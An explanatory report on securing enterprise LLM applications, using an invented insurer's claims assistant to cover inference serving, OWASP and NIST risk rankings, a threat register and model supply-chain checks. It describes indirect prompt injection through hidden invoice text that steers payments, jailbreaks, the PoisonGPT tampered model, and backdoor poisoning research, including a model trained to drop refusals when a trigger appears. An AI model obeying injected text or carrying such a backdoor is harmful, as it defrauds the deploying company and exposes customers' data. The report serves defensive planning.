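# Securing large language model applications in enterprise datacenters: safety, integrity and availability

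## How an enterprise LLM application works and what must be protected

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and computes, one small piece at a time, what text is likely to follow. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply to answer a person or to act. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, counts user interfaces, databases and the modules that process input and output as parts of the system alongside the model, and any of them can bring in a vulnerability. Companies run these applications in their own or rented datacenters and connect them to internal documents, customer records and tools that can send an email or start a payment.

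The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the survey, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 64% of the uses were internal, such as document analysis and data extraction, and 36% were customer-facing.

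An invented insurer that has moved past the proof of concept serves as an example. Its claims assistant uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. The model runs in the insurer's own datacenter on a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. The assistant searches policy documents, manuals and claim files, and it can propose payments, which a person then releases. Claims handlers use the full version, while policyholders use a narrower one, without the payment tool, through the customer website.

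### One claims question, from login to log

A claims handler opens a claim for water damage and asks the application whether the policy covers the burst pipe and how much the insurer should pay. When she logged in, the company's ordinary identity service sent the application her identity, the claims she may open and the largest payment she may propose.

Every call from the application to a model goes through an LLM gateway, a service that routes requests, holds the access keys, and records and limits use. At the insurer, the gateway checks that the claims department has budget left and picks the server that will handle the request.

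The model's weights contain nothing about this policyholder, so the application searches stored documents and places the results in the model's input. This step is called retrieval, and the approach is often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Typically, a small model turns the question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a database returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. For the question about the burst pipe, it returns three policy clauses, a page of the claims manual and the plumber's invoice, which the policyholder uploaded last week.

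Next the application assembles the prompt, the complete text the model will receive. It joins the system prompt (standing instructions from the insurer's developers), a description of the available tools, the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the handler's question. The result is one continuous text that contains both the developers' words and the plumber's.

The gateway forwards that text to the inference engine, the server software, such as vLLM or SGLang, that runs a model for many users at once. The engine returns text, which may be an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a request in an agreed format, for example to look up earlier payments or to propose a payment of €2,300 to a certain account. The model cannot do either of these things itself. Application code reads the request and decides whether to carry it out. If so, it runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt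 and sends the longer prompt back to the engine. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of workflow into eight stages, from the user's first prompt to the delivered reply, and notes that the middle stages can loop. Each pass can bring in more text from outside.

Finally, the application and the gateway log who asked, which documents the search returned, what the prompt and the reply contained, and which tools ran. If someone questions the €2,300 in March, the log is the only record of what the model received in January.

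### Inside the inference engine

The engine first splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes. Each token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both the prompt and the reply. If a claim file exceeds this limit, the prompt can include only extracts from it.

*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes the two phases that follow, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the engine processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in the KV cache, an area of GPU memory, to avoid recomputing them. In decoding, it produces the reply one token at a time, and for every new token it reads the request's whole cache and adds an entry. Computing speed limits prefill, while the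 speed of reading memory limits decoding. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform and found that the time to first token, the delay before the reply starts to arrive, grew mainly with input length, and the total duration with output length.

Each decoding step reads the entire model from memory, which is inefficient if it produces a token for only one user. Engines therefore process many requests together in a batch. Early systems fixed the batch in advance and waited for its slowest request to finish, which left the slots of shorter requests idle. Continuous batching lets a finished request leave and a waiting one join after every step. *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating LLM servers, traces the technique to a system named Orca. Once the batch stays full, the memory available for the KV cache limits how many requests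 the server can hold.

So the insurer's handlers share more than a network address. Their requests pass through the same GPUs in the same step, and their cached data lie in the same memory. Ramani and Tantawi approximate the time of one step as

T = α + Xδ

where α is a fixed overhead, X the number of active requests and δ the average work that each of them adds. Longer prompts and replies raise δ, and with it everyone's waiting time. The model that Ramani and Tantawi built on this predicted the average gap between tokens with an error of about 5% for one small model and 8% for another, on a single GPU type under light to moderate load. The insurer would have to fit the constants to its own server, and could expect worse predictions on the morning after a storm, because the model assumes steadier arrivals than real traffic shows.

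### Safety, integrity and availability

Safety means that the application does not produce output or take actions that harm people or the company, whether or not anyone is attacking it. At the insurer, safety fails without any attack when the assistant wrongly tells a policyholder that the deadline for an appeal has passed and the family gives up a valid claim. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, recounts a similar real case. An airline's chatbot misstated the company's bereavement policy, the airline refused to honour what the chatbot had promised, and a Canadian tribunal made it pay the customer $812.02.

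Integrity means that models, data, software and outputs are what they should be, and that nobody has altered or steered them without authorization. It fails when hidden text in a repair invoice leads the assistant to propose a payment to a stranger's account. The weights on the server are unchanged and every program works as written, but an outsider has steered the output. Moia and colleagues likewise class jailbreaks, in which a user's prompts get around a model's built-in restrictions, as attacks on integrity, even though the model file stays the same.

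Availability means that the application answers authorised users in acceptable time and at acceptable cost. If an analyst at the insurer submits four thousand complete claim files for summary at nine in the morning, the cache fills, and handlers who are on the phone with customers wait minutes for a short answer. The definition includes cost because a service that answers everyone promptly but spends its annual budget by April will not stay available for long.

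In an LLM application, a data leak is usually the consequence of some other failure. Either someone has steered the model into revealing data it can reach, which is a loss of integrity, or the barrier between two users of the same server has failed, which is a loss of isolation. Security textbooks usually put confidentiality first, beside integrity and availability. Moia and colleagues keep that scheme, and their list of threats to running systems includes 17 that aim at stealing data, but they also name sensitive data among the things an attacker can gain by breaking integrity. One exception is a model that memorised customer records during training, which can output them when an authorised user asks an innocent question. Preventing that depends on the choice of training data.

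### Why ordinary application security is necessary but not enough

LLM applications still need conventional security. The insurer needs strong logins, patched servers, encrypted connections and a network that blocks outside access to the engine. IBM's *Securing Generative AI Solutions*, a reference design, starts with identity and access management, then adds controls on what the agent may do, with monitoring throughout. OWASP (2026), a community body for software security, keeps a separate ranking of risks for LLM applications. Four properties of these applications explain why conventional controls leave gaps.

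**Instructions and data share one channel.** Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application, as when a policyholder on the website poses as an administrator and demands the insurer's fraud rules. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, an email or a tool result, like the hidden line in the invoice. The handler who triggers an indirect injection is innocent and may never see it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising a product-review page that contains concealed text stating that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator.

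Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Web developers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same solution for LLMs. An LLM has no separate place for commands and only predicts the next token in a sequence. Developers can mark untrusted passages, and model makers can train a model to give them less weight. Both measures make a successful attack less likely, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. This is a judgement about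 current LLMs, not a proof, but a company deciding this year what its assistant may access should plan as if it is correct.

**Outputs vary.** Most applications pick each token partly at random, but an ordinary server can give different replies to the same prompt even without that randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending the same prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the engine always picks the most likely token, and getting 80 different replies. They differed because the load on the server changes the batch size, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. Occasionally this changes which token is most likely. The first difference was harmless, with 992 replies placing Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

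In a tool call, the token that differs could be a digit. If the insurer's assistant passes a test once under light load, that is weak evidence that it will pass under heavy load, so testers have to repeat each case and report how often it passes. Thinking Machines made all 1,000 replies identical by rewriting the low-level arithmetic routines. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of that method took 42 seconds to do work that the standard engine finished in 26.

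**One request can require thousands of times as much work as another.** In the traffic that Nixon and colleagues studied, inputs ran from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens and outputs mostly from 10 to 1,000. By Ramani and Tantawi's account of decoding, the engine accesses about m(n + (m + 1)/2) cache entries to write m tokens after a prompt of n tokens. A 100-token question with a 10-token answer therefore needs about a thousand accesses, while a 100,000-token file with a 1,000-token answer needs about a hundred million, some 95,000 times as many. The number of tokens to compute rises only about 900-fold, so the ratio of total work lies between the two figures, ignoring the fixed overhead of each step.

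Loops of tool calls widen the spread further. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the median session cost $0.61 at published prices, while the 99th percentile cost $178. Nearly 60% of the spending went on rereading the accumulated context at every step. The insurer's assistant handles claims rather than code, but it resends its growing prompt in the same way. A conventional limit on requests per minute is therefore a poor measure of the load a user can create.

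**The model may have permissions that its user lacks.** Developers often give an assistant one service account for everything. If the insurer's account can open every claim file, a handler who is allowed to see only household claims in one region can get the others by asking the assistant. So can someone who writes a request into an invoice that the assistant reads. Security engineers call a privileged program a "confused deputy" when a less privileged party gets it to act on their behalf. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because no patch removes the confusion, and concludes that designers must limit what it can do.

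One remedy is to limit the assistant's rights to those of the person using it, and IBM includes a component for this purpose. This stops a curious handler from using the assistant to exceed her own rights, but it doesn't prevent an attack through hidden text in an invoice. The handler is allowed to propose payments, so the assistant can also propose one when the hidden text instructs it to. David C passes on a stricter rule, under which the system's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. Applied strictly, this would forbid the assistant to propose a payment straight after reading an invoice, which is a good part of what the insurer bought it for.

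### Who is responsible for what

The insurer's share of these duties depends on where the model runs. Microsoft divides an AI service into platform, application and usage layers. It advises companies to begin with finished products, which it also sells, because these leave the customer the least to secure. CoSAI uses five layers and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. Its matrices begin with rented infrastructure, so a company that runs the model in its own datacenter must also take on the infrastructure provider's duties.

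| Task | Model in own datacenter | Own model on rented cloud servers | Model through a supplier's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power, GPUs, physical network | Insurer | Cloud provider | Supplier |
| Operating system, inference engine, patches | Insurer | Insurer | Supplier |
| Choosing and checking the model | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer evaluates; supplier secures and maintains |
| Filters on input and output | Insurer | Insurer | Supplier for basic filters; insurer for its own application |
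| System prompt and user input | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Retrieved documents | Insurer | Insurer | Shared |
| User access and tool permissions | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer; shared if the supplier also runs the agent |
| Usage rules, staff training, legal compliance | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

When the insurer buys access through an API, the provider runs the engine and the hardware. The insurer keeps responsibility for its prompts, its permissions and most of the handling of its documents, which is where the hidden line in the invoice does its damage. Calling responsibility "shared" also fits poorly with CoSAI's own principle of one accountable party, and it doesn't establish who must act during an incident unless the contract states what each party does.

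CoSAI works through a case in which an injected prompt makes a customer chatbot expose personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it; the platform provider for isolation between tenants; the application developer for input checks and data access; and the company that deployed the application for classifying the data and having an incident plan. The insurer's own departments fill the last three roles. The model provider is an organisation that published the model as a file for download, and the insurer may have no support contract with it.

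## Deciding which threats to plan for

A company that reads the research on LLM attacks soon finds more threats than it can pay to prevent. Moia and colleagues' search for their review returned 2,217 references. The insurer needs a list of about ten threats, ranked so that it can decide where to spend first. A published ranking is a reasonable place to start, provided its users know how it was made.

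### The OWASP Top 10 for 2026

OWASP released the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. According to DCOD's French-language summary, *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), OWASP also sorts the ten risks by their place in an attack. Some are entry points, others amplify an attack already under way, and the rest are the final damage.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Place in an attack | Meaning |
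|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Entry | Text steers the model against its developers' intentions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Damage | Confidential data reach someone with no right to them |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Amplifier | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Entry | A model, dataset or software package arrives compromised |
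| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Entry | Manipulated data change the model's behaviour |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Damage | Uncontrolled use exhausts capacity or budget |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Damage | Wrong but credible output leads to a decision or an action |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Amplifier | Users extract system prompts, tool descriptions or other concealed text |
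| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Amplifier | Flaws in the search database let attackers alter results or infer other people's documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Amplifier | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

Earlier editions were based entirely on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the team built classifiers to read these records and that 6,639 had enough detail to categorize. The votes counted for three quarters of the weight and the incidents for one quarter. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads did not want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the judgment of people who do this work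 daily.

Averaging the ranks with those weights does not reproduce the final order. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten in the incident data, so its weighted rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second in both would score 2 and take first place. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's analysis, describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agree, yet that risk stayed second in the final order. OWASP must have combined something more detailed than ranks, or let its interpretation of the data influence the order.

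The vote and the data also both supported ranking excessive agency higher. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objected in ReversingLabs' article that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own weaknesses. That may matter for agents that maintain software, but the insurer's assistant doesn't repair anything, and being able to propose payments doesn't make it more secure.

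OWASP limits this list to models that serve as a component of an application. Once a model has tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences, OWASP refers readers to its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The claims assistant needs both lists because it has a payment tool.

### Why so few prompt injections appear in the records

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect": "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The low count could equally reflect what the databases record or who reports to them.

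*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned LLM components and appeared between January 2025 and January 2026. Two of the researchers independently sorted a random sample of 100 into OWASP's 2025 categories, and could assign an advisory to more than one. Supply chain applied to 44, excessive agency to 20, prompt injection to 18 and misinformation to none. An advisory names the faulty package, the affected versions and the type of coding error, but has no field for the model's role. If a fraudster tricks the insurer's assistant with an invoice, there may be no faulty package or patch to announce, so the event would probably never enter such a database.

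Still, prompt injection appeared in 18 advisories in 100, ranking third among the ten categories. The sorting method may explain part of the difference from OWASP's result. By the researchers' counts, 13 of the 18 also involved excessive agency or improper output handling, so a classifier that assigned each incident only to the category of its most visible effect could place most injections in other categories. The overlap is also large in OWASP's own work, which links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its agentic list, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

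Under-reporting is harder to measure. A company that loses money to an invoice containing a hidden prompt injection has little reason to disclose the loss, and may not know the injection caused it. The insurer would probably record the loss as ordinary claims fraud unless someone found the hidden instruction.

Security tests also give reason to doubt that defences have largely succeeded. Edgescan's *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection* reports that prompt injection was among the top ten critical and high-severity findings in 2025 tests of companies' internal systems. Edgescan sells such tests, and finding a weakness does not show that anyone has exploited it, but testers would find less if most companies had fixed the problem. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP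 Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

Some companies surely do block attacks, but the limits of the databases are a better-supported explanation for the low incident count. OWASP's data contain incidents and not attempts, so nobody can use them to tell blocked attacks from unrecorded ones. The explanation affects the budget. The insurer should buy more filters if they are keeping the count low, but if attacks are succeeding unnoticed, it should spend on limiting what a hijacked assistant can do and on logs that would reveal the hijacking. OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model, which favours the second course. Controlled tests are a better guide to the likelihood of a successful injection than public incident counts.

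### Why misinformation ranks higher in the incident data

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and combining the two moved it from ninth to seventh. Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation among their advisories, so most of OWASP's cases probably came from the AI-harm database, which covers bad outcomes whether or not any code was faulty. If so, misinformation's rank in the incident data depends partly on how many records each database supplied.

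That is a reason to distrust the exact rank, but it doesn't make wrong answers rare. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, points out that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the data show what has done harm. Security practitioners mostly worry about attackers, but a model can give a wrong answer without one. Seventh place is too low for the insurer's assistant, which answers questions about cover and deadlines all day and may get any of them wrong.

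### What NIST and the academic review add

OWASP's ten risks all concern applications that contain a model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing guidance with a wider scope, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025). It follows NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, whose six functions are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. OWASP's list has no counterpart to the third, because attackers can use AI to break into servers that run no AI.

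*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is still a preliminary draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but does not appear to have released one by early December. The insurer can use the profile as a checklist to find gaps, but has no final version to measure itself against.

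Two other NIST drafts cover related topics. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a draft on AI datacenters divides responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners, with the most falling to operators. An insurer with its own datacenter is both operator and tenant. NIST (2026) released the other draft, a taxonomy of attacks, on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence" in this draft is the Trump administration's term for AI.

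Moia and colleagues offer a way to shorten the list of threats. They rate the severity of each threat and match threats to six uses of LLMs, from chatbots to agents, and to design choices such as the origin of the input, the resources the model can reach, and whether it keeps learning after deployment. The insurer's assistant does not learn from its conversations, so the insurer can drop attacks that corrupt a model through user feedback. Indirect injection and leaks between users stay on the list because the assistant reads documents from strangers and its users share GPUs. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on research papers, which can prove that an attack is possible without showing that any criminal has used it.

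### What the EU AI Act requires

An organization may be legally required to plan for a threat even if the expected loss is small. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Their providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, make the systems resilient to errors and faults, and take suitable measures against attacks such as data poisoning and manipulated inputs.

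The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance. An assistant for household claims would probably fall outside it, but the insurer would have to reconsider if another department used the same system to price health cover. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

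### Who might attack

The likelihood of an attack depends on who would gain from it. Attackers who steal computing power want the insurer's GPUs, regardless of what business it is in. They look for stolen access keys and servers that anyone on the internet can reach, then run their own work at the owner's expense.

Criminals after data or money have more reason to choose an insurer, whose claim files contain addresses, bank details and sometimes medical reports. A policyholder who wants to commit fraud doesn't have to break in, because the insurer accepts uploaded invoices. Other criminals reach thousands of companies at once through shared software. Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a widely used LLM gateway, had been available from the Python package index for three hours in March, with nearly 47,000 downloads in that time.

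Insiders already have a login. A claims handler may look up a neighbour's claim, and an administrator can alter the system prompt or the claims manual, which affects every later answer. Targeted intruders pick one company and keep trying. Smaller companies have often left them out of their plans because they assumed that the skill needed for such attacks is scarce and expensive.

That assumption has weakened. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to break in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An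 earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran without their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A criminal would have to get around the safeguards of the public versions, and a real company may have staff who notice an intruder. The result therefore doesn't measure how likely a break-in at the insurer is, but the insurer would be unwise to assume that a skilled intrusion is too expensive to happen there. It should raise its estimate of that likelihood, assume that someone will eventually get past the outer defences, and pay for detection, which the simulated network lacked.

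### A threat register for the insurer

A threat register is a table that records each threat with its likelihood, its damage and the planned response. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft (Witte, 2026), uses such registers to include technical risks in a company's overall risk profile. At an insurer, that profile also includes storm losses and lawsuits, so it helps to express the technical risks in money.

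Each row should describe a whole event, from entry to damage. "Prompt injection" alone is incomplete, because it does no harm until the assistant discloses information or takes an action.

The insurer scores likelihood L from 1 to 5, where 1 means once in a hundred years, 3 once a year and 5 a hundred times a year. Damage D also runs from 1 to 5, from €1,000 per event to €10 million. Each step on either scale is a factor of ten, so adding the scores amounts to multiplying frequency by cost:

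expected loss per year ≈ 10^(L + D − 1) euros

A total of 5 stands for about €10,000 a year, 6 for €100,000 and 7 for €1 million. The estimates below are invented and assume ordinary security but no LLM-specific controls.

| Threat | Property affected | L | D | Total | Total without payment tool | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in invoices leads to payments into a fraudster's account | Integrity | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | Pay only into accounts verified outside the assistant |
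| Assistant misstates cover or a deadline | Safety | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | Show the policy clause beside each answer |
| Assistant misreads an amount and proposes too much | Safety | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Have ordinary code check amounts against claim limits |
| Hidden text makes the assistant disclose other customers' files | Integrity | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Search only the files of the open claim |
| Backdoored package or model reaches the server | Integrity | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Approve versions in advance and delay updates |
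| Intruder takes over the server and moves to other systems | Integrity, availability | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Isolate the server's network and monitor its connections |
| Handler reads claims that she may not open | Integrity | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Search with the handler's own rights |
| Outsider runs jobs with a stolen key | Availability | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Issue short-lived keys |
| One analyst's batch job blocks the handlers | Availability | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Set a token budget for each user |
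| GPU server fails on a busy day | Availability | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Keep spare capacity and a manual procedure |
| One user's cached data reach another | Isolation | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Separate handlers' and policyholders' caches |

The likelihood of an intruder would have been 1 before the AI Security Institute's result. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten changes a threat's total by one point, so payment fraud may not rank above the five threats that total 6. For those five, the insurer can start with the cheapest controls, such as restricting the search to the open claim.

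Removing the payment tool changes the ranking by more than the likely error in the estimates. A fraudster would now need a handler to copy an unfamiliar account number from the assistant's reply into the payment system, one claim at a time. Payment fraud falls from 7 to 4, a thousandfold reduction in expected loss. Misread amounts fall by one point because the handler enters the sum herself and may notice the error. Wrong answers, disclosure, backdoored software and intruders now tie for first place. The same column roughly applies to the policyholders' version, which never had the tool, but disclosure is more likely there because strangers can type into it directly.

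The insurer could also keep the tool and verify the accounts. If verification stopped 99 of every 100 fraudulent payments, the expected loss from fraud would drop to €10,000 a year, compared with €1,000 without the tool. Misread amounts would still cost €100,000 a year, compared with €10,000 without it. On these figures, the tool is worth keeping only if it saves more than €99,000 a year in handlers' time, because it adds €9,000 in fraud losses and €90,000 in losses from ordinary mistakes.

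## Checking models, data, packages and suppliers before use

A backdoored package or model is one of five threats with a total score of 6 in the insurer's threat register, and either could arrive through an ordinary download. According to *AI's Weakest Link*, an opinion article in Business Today, a representative production AI system contains around 50 open-source projects, which bring in about 12,000 packages and 400 million lines of code. The insurer's staff cannot read that much code, but they can send every model, dataset and package through one procedure and configure the servers to install nothing else.

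### The admission procedure

1. Record the origin: who published the item, where the insurer downloaded it, the exact version, the licence and what else it needs in order to run.
2. Verify the signature and the hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes it.
3. Scan the files for malware, known vulnerabilities and formats that can run code.
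4. Load the item on an isolated machine that has no internet access, company passwords or customer data. Log every attempt to open a connection or start another program.
5. Test it on the insurer's own cases, such as several hundred old claims questions with known answers.
6. Have a named person approve it, other than the one who asked for it.
7. Pin the version. Copy the approved files to an internal store and let servers install only from there, by hash. A label such as "latest" may point to a different file tomorrow.

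Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends many of the same steps, starting with an inventory. The procedure has to be repeated for every update, which is manageable for a model that changes twice a year but laborious for packages that change every week.

Packages nevertheless deserve the most attention, so the insurer should automate the procedure for them first. Jaushin Lee, who runs the security company Zentera Systems, says in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026) that most current incidents hit package repositories and developers' everyday work. Altered model weights and poisoned search databases still appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. Lee advises companies to isolate parts of their network before buying AI monitoring tools, but his estimate of where incidents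 occur matches the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues sorted, in which supply chain was the largest category.

### Model files that can run code

Many models, especially older ones, come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can include function calls, so loading the file can start a program with all the rights of the person or service that loaded it. In February 2024, according to Business Today, researchers disclosed that roughly 100 models on Hugging Face, the main download site for open-weight models, ran code in this way.

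NVIDIA describes a defensive use of the same property. A company can hide a canary, code that alerts its owner, in its own pickle files and learn of a theft when the thief loads the model.

A safetensors file consists of a header, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies them into memory and has nothing to execute, so the file could run code only through a bug in the loader itself. The insurer should refuse pickle files on its production servers. If it needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it can convert the file on the isolated machine and admit the converted copy.

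This removes one danger from one file, but a model download also includes a tokenizer, which translates between text and tokens, and sometimes Python code for an unusual design. ControlPlane describes how an altered tokenizer file can change a model's output while the weights stay the same. The change can target a symbol that appears in every tool call, such as a closing square bracket. At the insurer, that could affect every payment the assistant proposes, so the hash check has to cover the whole download.

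### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a model by using a private key to produce a code that anyone can check with the matching public key. The Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files, so a change to the tokenizer makes the check fail, as does a change to the weights.

A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since they were signed, and that the signer controlled the publisher's key or account at the time. It does not prove what the training data contained or whether the signer was entitled to use the key.

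Signature checks can expose an altered model that passes benchmarks. In 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J to give false historical facts and uploaded it to Hugging Face. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* reports that the altered model, PoisonGPT, passed benchmarks and gave the false answers only to specific prompts. A check against a signature from GPT-J's real developers would have exposed the copy. The same check would not have detected poisoned data that those developers had unknowingly used in training, because their signature would still have been valid.

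Business Today correctly argues that signed statements about a file's history only move trust from the file to the signer. This is still an improvement, because the insurer then has to trust one known developer instead of everyone who can upload a file.

OWASP, quoted by SC Media, warned that "most models are distributed without cryptographic signatures". Blocking unsigned models, as Infosecurity Magazine advises, would therefore leave the insurer few to choose from. The insurer can instead download a model from the developer's official account, compare its hash with one obtained through a separate channel, and sign the approved copy with its own key. This protects the model against later tampering inside the datacenter, but not against anything that happened before the download.

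### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training documents to change how a model behaves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's training text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones were trained on more text. The other half, all of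 the two smallest sizes, received half or double that ratio. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

Each of these documents began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger and ended in several hundred random tokens. The model was meant to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

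With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If an attacker had needed to supply 0.1% of the tokens, as was previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length, some 600 times as many.

Researchers had expected a large training set to dilute a backdoor, but it therefore does not, at least up to 13 billion parameters. This does not show that released models contain working backdoors. The tested backdoor produced gibberish, which is easy to notice and of little use to a thief, and one that makes an assistant propose payments to a certain account might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they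 call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Their results on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, matter more to a company that trains on its own records. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the attack worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally.

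If the insurer fine-tuned its model on old claim files, every policyholder who had ever sent a letter would have contributed training data. The insurer should record the source of each document and limit how many may come from any one person. That limit should be a fixed number, because a percentage would let an attacker contribute more documents as the dataset grows.

### What scanners and tests can find

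A malware scanner looks for code in a model file and cannot determine how the model will behave. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the tester would have to include the trigger by chance. If the trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible triggers. Trying them all at a million tests per second would take more than 30 years.

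Backdoor scanners narrow the search by looking for short inputs that change the output unusually strongly, or for abnormal activity inside the model. Both approaches depend on a guess about the attack. For example, a scanner that searches for a fixed phrase can miss a backdoor that responds to a topic, a writing style or news of a certain event. Souly and colleagues list detection after training among the defences that need more research.

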